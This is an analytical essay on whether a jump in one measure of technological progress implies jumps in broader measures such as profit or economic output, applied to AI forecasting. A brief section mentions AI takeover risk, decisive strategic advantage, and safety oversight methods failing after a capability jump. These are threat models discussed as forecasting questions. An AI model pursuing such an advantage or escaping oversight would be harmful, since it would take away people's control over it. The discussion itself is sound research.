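# Whether a jump in one measure of technological progress implies jumps in others

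## What counts as a discontinuity, and on which metric

A new technology sometimes pushes one measure of progress decades or centuries ahead of its earlier trend. That alone doesn't show whether other measures, especially broad ones such as profit or economic output, also jump, or what to conclude if they don't.

The question comes from AI forecasting. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know whether AI would at some point leap far beyond its earlier performance. To get a baseline, the group looked for such leaps in the history of other technologies, including explosives, ships, bridges, telegraph cables and chess programs. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 case studies.

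### Measuring a jump

A metric is any quantity tracked over time to measure progress, such as explosive energy per kilogram or profit per dollar invested. A discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that puts a metric far above what its past trend predicted. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once, beyond the progress already due. Measuring in years lets readers compare jumps in metrics with different units, such as those for ships and telegraph cables.

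AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a worked example. A quantity has been rising by 2 units a year, and its last reading was 600. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate needs 100 years. Five of those years really have gone by, so the jump is 95 years. In general, if the metric stood at $x_0$ in year $t_0$ and at $x_1$ in year $t_1$, and had been rising by $r$ a year,

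$$\text{size in years} = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so a metric that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at the earlier rate all at once has not jumped. The formula also divides by the earlier rate, so the same gain counts as a larger jump when the earlier trend was slower. The same 200 units would have been a jump of only 5 years if the quantity had been rising by 20 units a year. The size in years therefore measures how wrong a forecast based on the old trend would have been, not how much anybody gained.

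AI Impacts counts jumps of at least 10 years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. Many jumps of at least 10 years are still not very surprising, because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to justify much confidence in any particular trend line. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

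In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace judged only 20 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more in the collection to be robust. One of these was the Pyramid of Djoser, which the Egyptians built to 62.5 metres after record building heights had taken seven thousand years to climb from 5 metres to 13. The next record, the Meidum pyramid, was also a large jump by the formula, but Grace did not count it as robust because the trend was unclear after one such leap. Grace made these judgements by eye, without a statistical test. Some filter of this kind is necessary, though, because a mere wobble in one metric gives no reason to expect anything else to move with it.

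### Choosing the trend

The size of a jump depends on the choice of $r$. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly follow something else. It picks the stretch of history that looks like the current trend, takes the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch, and reconsiders which stretch to use at each new data point. It starts a new trend only after two surprising points in a row.

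In the worked example, the size of the jump depends on the shape of the curve. If the quantity had been growing exponentially, by a third of a percent a year (2 on a base of 600), the climb from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years instead of 100, and the jump would shrink from 95 years to 81. The difference can be far larger in real cases. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against exponential growth in the size of Royal Navy warships, it was about 400 years early. But as Grace points out, warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

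The number of jumps in the land speed record, the highest speed anyone has reached in a vehicle on land, depends on whether the past trend is drawn as one straight line or several shorter ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump of more than ten years against a single line through all the records, but it finds four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, against several shorter lines.

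The disagreement comes from the choice of past trend, as land speed records show. On 2 October 1964 a jet car called Wingfoot Express reached 413 mph, and three days later another, Green Monster, reached 434. Over the previous quarter of a century the record had risen by about 1.8 mph a year, so the extra 21 mph was nearly 12 years' worth of progress. But since 1898, when the record was 39 mph, it had risen by an average of 5.7 mph a year, and at that rate 21 mph takes less than four years. The two methods differ even more for ThrustSSC, the car that beat a 1983 record by 80 mph in September 1997. Measured against a line drawn from 1965 to 1983, which rises by about 2 mph a year, that was 39 years of progress in 14, a jump of 25 years. Measured against the line from 1898, the new record came two or three years later than expected.

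Grace thinks there is arguably a case for the shorter lines here, since each is so well defined. That seems right, because a forecaster in 1963 with the last 25 years of records had little reason to expect 5.7 mph a year. But the choice is still a judgement, so anyone who reports a jump should also report the line it departs from.

AI forecasters now have the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) on an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Seven months is too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' cut-offs, but it is large relative to the trend, which goes back only to early 2025.

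Whether Mythos is a discontinuity in more general ability depends on which companies' models are included in the trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos breaks the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies, because Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and was now narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the analysis is meaningful. In the system card containing Mythos's test results, Anthropic also reports an upward bend in its own trend, but adds that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method.

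### Level and rate of progress

Between 2 October 1964 and 15 November 1965, jet cars raised the land speed record from 413 mph to 601 mph. At the earlier rate of 1.8 mph a year, that gain would have taken about a century. Yet none of the records in this run counts as a jump of more than 13 years. The reason is presumably AI Impacts' rule about two surprises in a row, which made the steeper line the trend after Green Monster and the car that followed it. A gain of 58 mph in two days was still far more than the new trend predicted, but at 164 mph a year it amounted to only about four months of progress, far short of ten years.

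The main change in those months was in the rate of progress, which rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year. A jump in level raises the metric once, and progress may then continue at its old rate. A change in rate need not produce a large jump at any single point, but the gap between the metric and its old trend keeps growing. A metric that moves $k$ times as fast as before gains $k-1$ years on its old trend every year. The arrival of the new technology is a third, separate event. The first jet car to take the record, in 1963, was neither ahead of the trend nor part of the period of fast progress.

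Jumps and changes of rate tend to occur together. Grace found a relatively sharp change of rate in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is often the first sign of faster progress.

Recent AI progress has included changes in rate without much of a jump. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert needs to do it, and tracks the length at which the best model succeeds about half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of this length at around 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, and noted that the speed-up had not involved any very large jumps.

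### Metrics that start at zero

The method deliberately excludes jumps from zero. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because there had been no earlier progress, the formula divides by zero and gives a jump of infinitely many years. Presumably every metric that starts at zero has one such jump, so these jumps are common and mostly uninteresting. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets them aside for separate treatment, since AI might still take some important metric from zero straight to a high value.

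### Narrow and broad metrics

Starts from zero get rarer as the metric gets broader. New scooter brands appear often, but the first scooter of any kind appeared only once. Breadth matters for ordinary jumps too. A narrow metric tracks one feature or task. A broad metric tracks a general goal that many features, tasks and technologies serve, such as the cost of transport, profit or economic output. Breadth is a matter of degree. Miles per dollar on a Xootr scooter is narrower than miles per dollar on scooters, which is narrower than miles per dollar by any means of transport. AI Impacts expects each of these to be smoother than the one before.

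One invention can move many metrics at once. A better cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might raise the amount of cotton a gin can clean per minute in a laboratory and the amount a worker cleans in a day. It might also change the number of injuries, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the value of cotton. Someone who wants to find a jump can always look for a metric narrow enough to contain one. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one grocery store, around the time Grace's household found out that the store's seltzer was the cheapest. The investigation excludes such narrow metrics and those that nobody is trying to improve.

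AI Impacts also sorts metrics by how close they come to what people want from an activity:

- A *feature* is a good characteristic that does not come close to covering the purpose. Ship size is one. People want ships in order to carry things, and the owners of the Great Eastern apparently never filled its holds.
- A *performance proxy* is roughly the purpose itself, such as the amount of cotton ginned per person per day.
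- A *value proxy* is roughly what the activity is worth once its costs are taken into account, such as the real price of books.

Features in the collection jumped more often than performance proxies. Sorting metrics this way overlaps with sorting them by breadth, but the two are not the same. For example, the price of books is a value proxy because it reflects costs as well as performance, but it covers only one product, while economic output covers all products.

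### Why forecasters of AI care

AI Impacts argues that if advanced AI arrives in a large jump, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, take people by surprise, and cause large shifts in power. At the extreme, one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. Planning for that outcome is arguably worthwhile only to the extent that a large jump is likely. If a large jump is coming, it is also less useful to research when current trends will reach human level, and more useful to research how to prepare and what would give warning.

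People who work on AI safety have more specific worries about jumps, several of which appear in the post *takes on takeoff*. Safety techniques that work before a jump may fail after it, especially those in which AI systems supervise slightly more capable ones. A jump may also leave little time between the first serious warning and a catastrophe, and it makes a slowdown harder to coordinate.

These worries remain even if progress is smooth. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* separates three things that people tend to confuse: whether progress breaks from its earlier curve, how steep the curve is, and how much calendar time there is. A jump might alert people, though perhaps too late. Slow, continuous progress might go unnoticed because people get used to each step.

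Forecasters have also often been surprised by trends that were steeper than they thought. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra had to choose between the long-run doubling time on METR's metric and a faster recent one, and settled on a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts of automated AI research forward to 2027 because METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its historical rate, which is a change of rate rather than a jump (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

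A company whose model is seven months ahead on cybersecurity tests gains power over its rivals only if the lead carries over into something wider, such as money, military strength or research speed. AI Impacts names the share of the world's wealth owned by a single entity as one socially important metric. People can reasonably worry before that metric changes, but a forecaster who has only benchmark scores needs some reason to think the wider metric will change too.

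## The argument that an important jump must show up more broadly

AI Impacts offered such a reason in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published in February 2018 and last updated in May 2020. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. AI Impacts collected arguments that AGI will arrive with a jump and answered each of them. The reason appears in its answer to the argument it calls "starting high".

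### Starting high

AI Impacts thinks large jumps are rare, but that judgement excludes metrics that start at zero, which are the subject of the starting-high argument. When someone built the first roller coaster, the number of roller coasters went from zero to one, which hardly matters. But the most joy that anyone had ever had from a roller coaster also went from zero to some positive amount. A new technology can start several metrics at once, some more interesting than a count of units, and a forecaster can't infer how high those metrics will start from the rarity of ordinary jumps. Since these metrics have no earlier rate of progress to compare with, "high" here means high in their effect on society.

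Some features do start high. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was about 40 feet wide, and no albatross-sized version came before it. Width matters little to society, but if unimportant metrics can start high, perhaps important ones can too. AGI might be especially prone to this because it would be novel. A mature AGI would also be far beyond present abilities, which suggests that even a minimal one might have large effects. Some people add that AGI cannot come in versions that work badly. AI Impacts says it does not understand this last claim well enough to relay it, but guesses that the precursors of AGI might be useless, as half a word processor is.

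AI Impacts replies that people were nearly always already pursuing the same good outcomes by other means. For example, people were having fun long before the first roller coaster. So if a new trait matters a great deal, some quantity that people already tracked should jump too. AI Impacts imagines an AGI with a new trait strong enough to revolutionise the economy, and finds it hard to believe that the "ability to turn resources into financial profit" would not also change abruptly.

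This reply makes the rarity of jumps relevant to the forecast again, even when a new metric has no history. If an important start requires a jump in a metric with a long history, such as profit, and such jumps are rare, then important starts are rare too.

AI Impacts also saw no sign that important technologies begin with bigger jumps. Of the jumps it had documented by then, nuclear weapons were arguably very important, but high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes were not. It adds that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, then humans prove that lesser general intelligences can work.

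Later evidence mostly supports this. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project had to work fast, in secret and with extremely scarce material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa infers that a state spending billions of dollars might likewise develop an AI capability whose first version is already dangerous.

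These are impressions rather than statistics, and Korzekwa gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the post's four patterns is mostly wrong. The pattern also depends on what counts as the first version. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was good enough to pump water out of coal mines, but someone could instead count the weaker steam-powered devices of antiquity as the first version.

### The argument step by step

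Written out in steps, AI Impacts' reply looks like this:

1. An important metric serves some broader goal.
2. People were already pursuing that goal by other means, so the metric for it has a past trend.
3. A large enough gain on the important metric moves the broader metric abruptly.
4. So if no broader metric jumps, the new technology was not important at the time.

Premises 1 to 3 amount to the claim that an important jump always brings a broader jump. The conclusion is the contrapositive, that a jump without a broader jump is not important. The two statements are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts the claim has to accept the conclusion, and an exception to one is an exception to the other.

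Suppose a company invents a pill that replaces a night's sleep. The new metric, hours of sleep replaced per pill, goes from zero to eight.

Premise 1 holds easily. People want the pill because they want more waking hours for work or leisure. But the broader goal might not be economic. A general who gives the pill to an army serves a goal that doesn't appear in any company's accounts, so someone who tracks only profit or economic output could miss the pill's most important use.

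Premise 2 also looks right, because coffee, electric light and night shifts had already lengthened the waking day. AI Impacts makes the same point about software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines almost at once, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts grants that if someone suddenly produced human-level AGI software, it would be far better than what computers were running before, but in that case other metrics would already have jumped.

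However, a goal can have a trend that nobody recorded. If no one kept good figures on waking hours, the pill could produce a jump in them that no one could demonstrate. AI Impacts concedes something similar when it says it may have systematically failed to look properly at very broad metrics.

Premise 3 is the weakest. If the company can make only a thousand pills a day, average waking hours will not visibly change. If everyone takes the pill, a factory that already runs around the clock still produces no more than before, because its machines are a bottleneck, a step that has not improved and so limits the gain from steps that have. The price of the pill also matters. AI Impacts argues elsewhere on the same page that people who see a large prize ahead will spend heavily to reach it, which uses up much of the gain.

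The words "large enough" in premise 3 may also make the argument circular. If they mean "large enough to move a broader metric abruptly", the premise is true by definition. AI Impacts comes close to this when it writes that a technology which produced no jump in any broader goal "would not be interesting". To avoid circularity, importance must be measured separately, for example by how much users would pay to keep the technology, before anyone looks at the broader metric.

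The conclusion is only about an invention's importance at the time. The pill might sell slowly at first and then spread steadily until, twenty years later, half the world takes it. It would then be one of the most important inventions in history, even though no broad metric had jumped. The laser took a similar path on a smaller scale. According to Korzekwa, the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and every six months on average for more than fifteen years after the first laser in 1960. A smooth broad metric is a reason to think that the dim first laser was unimportant in 1960, but not that lasers were unimportant overall.

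The conclusion also doesn't cover the later effects of the first version. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI before economic metrics show anything unusual. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which announced the AI Impacts collection, Grace (2018) also allows that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, but considers this less likely.

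### How broader metrics contain narrower ones

Invented numbers for AI Impacts' scooter example illustrate why a jump for one brand is smaller for all scooters and smaller still for all transport. Suppose the best Xootr goes from 10 miles per dollar to 20 overnight. If the best rival scooter already managed 16, the record for all scooters rises from 16 to 20, a 25% gain instead of a doubling. If a bicycle already managed 50, the record for all transport doesn't change.

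A record therefore reflects only the part of a jump that exceeds everything else already available. In contrast, each extra mile per dollar on a Xootr raises the average for all transport, though the rise may be too small for anyone to notice. The effect on an average also depends on how it is weighted. The atomic bomb would be one small entry in an average for military technology that counted every kind of weapon equally, but it might dominate one that weighted weapons by their effect on war.

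AI Impacts thinks that jumps in the narrowest metrics are often uninteresting because those metrics include a detail that nobody values for itself, such as the brand. For example, on the day Apple releases an operating system update, the number of people using that version jumps, but the total number of operating system users doesn't.

Grace similarly expected jumps in the top speed of Volkswagens to mostly disappear in the top speed of all cars, and jumps in the top speed of cars to mostly disappear in that of all transport. But Grace doubted whether this makes sense, because a broad metric can bend sharply when one smooth trend overtakes another. Suppose the altitude record for rockets climbs steadily, and the record for everything else climbs more slowly from a higher starting point. When the rockets pull ahead, the overall record suddenly starts to rise faster, although progress in each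 category has stayed smooth. A sharp bend in a broad metric is therefore poor evidence that some narrow metric jumped. This does not refute AI Impacts' argument, which goes from narrow jumps to broad ones.

### Must some broader metric jump, or every one?

AI Impacts words its claim in two ways. In the reply it writes that there would "generally" be some broader metric that also jumps. When it lists what would change its mind, it describes a high start as something that "should necessarily" produce jumps in broader metrics. The two wordings leave room for at least three claims:

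- *Some*: when an important narrow metric jumps, at least one broader metric jumps too.
- *Every*: when an important narrow metric jumps, all the broader metrics jump too.
- *Likelier*: when a narrow metric jumps, a jump in a given broader metric becomes more probable than it would otherwise have been.

Not every jump in one measure shows up in a broader one. AI Impacts found that two New York skyscrapers, the Singer Building in 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower in 1909, each put the record height for buildings more than 300 years ahead of its trend. Neither caused a jump in the record for structures of all kinds, because the Eiffel Tower was already taller.

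Building height may not be important enough to be a fair test, but nuclear weapons were. They put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, which is closer to what buyers want. AI Impacts calls the evidence for this finding weak.

The nuclear case does not refute the *some* claim, but it may be too weak a test. A defender who finds no jump in destruction per dollar can look at the damage one bomber can do in one flight, and then at the number of cities a country can threaten in a day. Grace notes that people can define arbitrarily many similar trends, and so finds the number of events that caused jumps more interesting than the number of jumps. If the defender may choose the broader metric after the event, almost nothing could count against the *some* claim.

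People who believe that progress is always smooth have the same freedom, since they can usually find some metric that changed smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects abrupt change, objected to this kind of reasoning in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion of Paul Christiano's case for gradual AI progress. People who look hard enough in hindsight can find a sense in which a premise was true, even if it isn't the sense that matters.

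The remedy is to state beforehand which broader metric should jump, by how much, and by when. AI Impacts does part of this by requiring a metric that people had measured before the new technology arrived, and it gives profit as an example.

The *likelier* claim is much safer, but it may not be worth much. Written as probabilities, it is

$$P(\text{broad jump} \mid \text{narrow jump}) > P(\text{broad jump}).$$

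In AI Impacts' collection, about 1.4% of the new data points in an average trend were large, robust jumps, and the group picked those trends because they looked likely to contain some. If a narrow jump doubled a chance of that size, the claim that a broad jump is *likelier* would be true, but the chance would still be under 3%. Similarly, a smooth broad metric makes it less probable that an important narrow metric jumped, but does not rule it out. How much less probable depends on how much a narrow jump raises the chance of a broad one, so a forecaster needs an estimate of that increase to use the claim.

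AI Impacts probably means something between *some* and *likelier*, namely that an important jump nearly always moves at least one broader metric. That is reasonable to believe, but it can be tested only on a metric that everyone has agreed on in advance.

### What "ability to turn resources into profit" means

Profit is the obvious candidate for such a metric, but AI Impacts leaves the phrase undefined, and whether it jumps depends on the definition. One exact version starts with an actor $i$, such as a company, that at time $t$ holds resources worth $K$ dollars at market prices. Let $\Pi_i(K, t, T)$ be the highest profit that the actor could expect to make from those resources over the next $T$ years, after paying its running costs. The ability to turn resources into profit is then

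$$A_i(t) = \frac{\Pi_i(K, t, T)}{K}.$$

The definition leaves open whose resources to count. If $i$ is always the inventor's company, the metric describes only one firm, so it isn't broad. A broad version uses either the highest value of $A_i$ that anyone in the economy can reach or the average over everyone. A single owner of a new technology can suddenly raise the highest value, but the average moves only when many people benefit or one owner benefits enormously. If the metric uses the highest value, $K$ has to be a large fixed sum, say a billion dollars, because small companies sometimes multiply their money many times without changing anything else in the economy.

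The period over which change is measured also matters. A trader who hears news a minute early can make a fortune in a day, while over twenty years almost any change looks gradual. One year is a sensible compromise.

The most important factor is whether the measurement comes before or after rivals copy the technology. Suppose a company turns $100 million of inputs into goods worth $110 million, a profit of 10 cents per dollar of inputs. It then invents a process that makes twice as many goods from the same inputs. While no rival has the process, and if the price of the goods holds, the company sells $220 million worth and makes $1.20 per dollar of inputs, twelve times as much as before. Once all its rivals copy the process, competition pushes the price down until profit is back at 10 cents. The companies can still make twice as many goods from the same inputs, but their customers now get the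 benefit. Someone who measured profit only before the invention and after the copying would see no change.

Innovators seem to keep very little of the benefit of their innovations, even at the start. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives economist William Nordhaus's estimates for American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators captured about 7% of the benefit at first, but those profits eroded by about 20% a year, leaving them with about 2.2% of the total. At that rate, an innovation worth a trillion dollars to society would earn its innovators $22 billion. Profit can therefore reflect only a small part of a very large gain. It can also jump when society gains little, for example when a company takes customers from its rivals without serving those customers any better.

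AI Impacts' reply works best if the measure is the highest profit any single actor could expect to make in one year from a billion dollars of resources, before rivals copy the technology and excluding development costs. With that definition, the reply is convincing for an AGI that its owner could use to revolutionise the economy, since the first owner could presumably sell its work for a great deal.

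But nobody measures how much profit a company could make. Company accounts record only the profit it did make. An owner who kept a powerful AI secret, or used it only for research or war, could make much more profit than before, but their recorded profit would stay the same. AI Impacts wants the broader metric to be something that people had previously measured, so it would have to use recorded profit, for which the argument is weaker.

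### What would count against the argument

AI Impacts lists three things that would make it take the starting-high argument more seriously. The first is a demonstration, such as a counterexample, that it is confused about the step from a high start to a jump in broader metrics. The second is historical data showing that technologies that became valuable tended to start high or produce jumps. The third is further arguments that AGI in particular is likely to start high.

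How hard it is to find a counterexample depends on which version of the claim is being tested. The skyscrapers of 1908 and 1909 are enough to refute the claim that an important jump must show up in every broader metric. A critic of the claim that it must show up in at least some broader metric would have to show that none of them jumped, and nobody can check them all. If both sides agree beforehand to use profit as the metric, the critic needs only an invention that was important in its first year but left the profit metric on its old trend.

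A discovery that anyone can use as soon as they hear of it would come close to being an important jump that doesn't show up more broadly. If a doctor announced that washing hands between patients prevents most deaths on a ward, and every hospital adopted the practice within a month, nobody would earn much from it, because there would be nothing to sell and rivals could copy it immediately. AI Impacts could reasonably answer that the death rate is the right broader metric here, but it would be choosing that metric after the jump had happened.

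Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published an account of the reasons to expect fast or slow AI progress at about the same time as AI Impacts did. He has also made a related argument about how often broad metrics jump. He would be surprised if a technology that few people were working on rapidly overtook the best existing methods at a task that people care about a lot, even one as broad as "make money". He accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks it accounts for a minority of progress.

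Christiano's reason is that valuable goals attract many people, and that a new technology is usually worse at first than the one it later replaces. In a small field, the new technology may get no attention until it is ahead. In a large field, people usually start to invest heavily well before then, so anyone who follows both trends can see in advance that the new technology will overtake the old one. Christiano allowed for exceptions. In the same exchange, he gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double within a single year before it had doubled over any four-year period.

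AI Impacts argues that a suddenly important technology would make a broad metric jump. To reach its conclusion about AGI, it also needs something like Christiano's claim that broad metrics rarely jump, which would make such a technology unlikely. But Christiano could be right even if AI Impacts is wrong. Broad metrics might rarely jump because important technologies often fail to move them, in which case their smooth history should not reassure someone worried about AGI.

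A critic of Christiano's argument objected that it depends on how broadly a field is defined. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers started, but a fair number were already working on flight in general, which included balloons and airships. The objection is weaker for a goal like making money, because almost everyone already pursues it. But such a broad metric covers so much activity that a single invention must be enormous, or spread very fast, to have a visible effect on it.

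## How much of a narrow jump reaches a broad metric

Arithmetic partly determines how big an invention must be to move a metric as broad as profit or output. Pass-through is the part of a jump on a narrow metric that shows up on a broader one. It depends mainly on how much people spend on whatever improved and how readily they use it in place of other things.

### Small gains

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the size of the gain times the activity's share, which is its sales divided by the value of everything sold to final users. If the share is 5%, a 1% gain raises total output by 0.05%.

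Intuitively, a 1% gain lets the activity make as much as before with about 1% less labour and material. Those inputs were 5% of the total, so the gain frees 0.05% of it for other work. In a competitive market, the freed inputs are worth about as much in their new use as in their old one. Hulten's proof assumes competition, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a fixed supply of labour and capital.

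The shares can add up to more than 100%, because some activities sell to others. Suppose an economy produces only bread, worth $100, and the bakers buy $40 of flour from millers. Baking has a share of 100% and milling a share of 40%. If both become 1% more productive, the economy gets 1.4% more bread, because there is more flour and each bag makes more loaves. An improvement in a technology that only businesses buy can therefore raise total output, even though households spend nothing on it directly.

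### Large gains

The rule fails for large gains because the share changes as the activity gets cheaper. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend Hulten's theorem to larger changes. The effect on total output then depends on factors the simple rule can ignore, including the links between industries, returns to scale and how easily producers can substitute one input for another, which alone can make an enormous difference.

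Suppose an activity accounts for 5% of costs and becomes 100 times cheaper overnight. If people had been getting 5% more of it per dollar each year, the jump equals $\ln 100/\ln 1.05 \approx 94$ years of progress at that rate. The broad metric is how much people get per dollar across all activities, and it had been rising by 2% a year.

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. When one input becomes 1% cheaper compared with the rest, they use about $\sigma$% more of it compared with the rest. If $\sigma$ is constant, an activity with share $s$ that becomes $k$ times cheaper changes the cost of everything together from 1 to

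$$P = \left[(1-s) + s\,k^{\sigma-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}},$$

or to $P = k^{-s}$ in the special case $\sigma = 1$. A dollar then buys $1/P$ times as much as before. Since the change happens overnight, there is no elapsed time to subtract, and the jump on the broad metric is $\ln(1/P)/\ln 1.02$ years.

- With elasticity 0, people use inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels get. The cost of everything falls to $0.95 + 0.05/100 = 0.9505$. A dollar buys 1.052 times as much, which is 2.6 years of progress.
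- With elasticity 1, buyers go on spending 5% of their budget on the activity and get 100 times as much of it. The cost falls to $100^{-0.05} = 0.794$. A dollar buys 1.26 times as much, or 11.6 years of progress.
- With elasticity 2, buyers move their spending towards the activity, as manufacturers might use a cheap plastic in place of wood and metal. The cost falls to $1/(0.95 + 0.05 \times 100) = 1/5.95 = 0.168$. A dollar buys 5.95 times as much, or 90 years of progress.

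The same 94-year jump on the narrow metric can therefore be invisible on the broad metric or appear as a jump almost as large. The table gives the jump on the broad metric, in years, for gains of other sizes.

| The activity becomes | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times cheaper | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 2 times cheaper | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
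| 10 times cheaper | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 18.8 |
| 100 times cheaper | 2.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 90 |
| free | 2.6 | 5.2 | no limit | no limit |

In the top row the elasticity hardly matters, which is why Hulten's rule works for small gains. The column for elasticity 1 shows the result of applying the rule repeatedly with the share fixed at 5%, while in the other columns the share changes. After the activity becomes 100 times cheaper, it accounts for only 0.05% of costs if proportions are fixed, so further improvements are worth almost nothing. With elasticity 2 it accounts for 84% of costs, and further improvements are worth far more than the first ones.

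A jump can be larger in years on the broad metric than on the narrow one, even though it can't be larger as a ratio in this example. With elasticity 2, the broad metric rises about sixfold, a jump of 90 years, while the narrow one rises a hundredfold, a jump of 94 years. The two are close in years because the broad metric had been improving more slowly, so each doubling counts for more years. If buyers dropped every other activity for the cheap one, the broad metric would also rise a hundredfold, a jump of 233 years.

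The broad jump is much larger when the activity makes up a larger share of costs. If the share is 50% and proportions are fixed, the cost of everything falls to $0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505$, a jump of about 34 years. But making the activity 10,000 times cheaper instead of 100 times would add only another half a year. Someone who watches only total output could barely tell the two technologies apart, although they might differ greatly in what else they could do.

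### Bottlenecks

Computer engineers know the fixed-proportions case as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued against connecting many processors as the way to make computers faster. Amdahl (1967) wrote that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might cut that share by half but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that this work alone would limit computers to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

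Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the usual formula for the law is the fixed-proportions cost index with time in place of money. If a fraction $f$ of a job has to run in sequence and $N$ processors share the rest, the job runs

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/N}$$

times as fast. With $f$ at a fifth, 100 processors make the job 4.8 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 5 times as fast.

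The law assumes that people run the same job on the faster machine. Justin Rattner of Intel points out in a note to a 2007 reprint of the paper that the sequential part can become negligible for larger problems. If a job on 100 processors spends a fifth of its running time on sequential work, a single processor would take about 80 times as long. The relevant speedup depends on whether the user wants to run a larger job or finish the same one sooner. A meteorologist who can use a much more detailed simulation gains far more than one who only wants the old simulation sooner. Elasticity captures the same difference in the economic formula.

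Economists call a similar idea "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, work out how much weak links could limit the gains from AI. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks, while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same. If the automated tasks had a share $s$ of costs, output rises by a factor of

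$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \quad \text{for } \sigma < 1.$$

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider the infinite automation of half of all labour, roughly the cognitive half, which earns a third of output. With an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises by about 19%, which they round down to 18%. With an elasticity of 0.75, output more than triples.

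These limits are lower than those in the table because nobody moves to another task. In the cost index, people can buy other inputs with the money they save. If the workers and machines from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones and are equally useful there, the exponent becomes $1/(1-\sigma)$. The gain from automating that third of the economy is then 78% instead of 19%, or 29 years of progress instead of 9. With fixed proportions and a 5% share, the gain is 5.3% if the workers and machines move and zero if they don't.

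The economist Matt Clancy makes the same distinction in *The Great Inflection*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. They discuss a world in which machines take over half the tasks needed for invention. If the displaced workers can't do anything else, invention goes no faster, because the tasks still done by people limit its speed, as the slowest worker limits an assembly line. If they retrain for the remaining tasks, each task gets twice as many people, and invention goes twice as fast.

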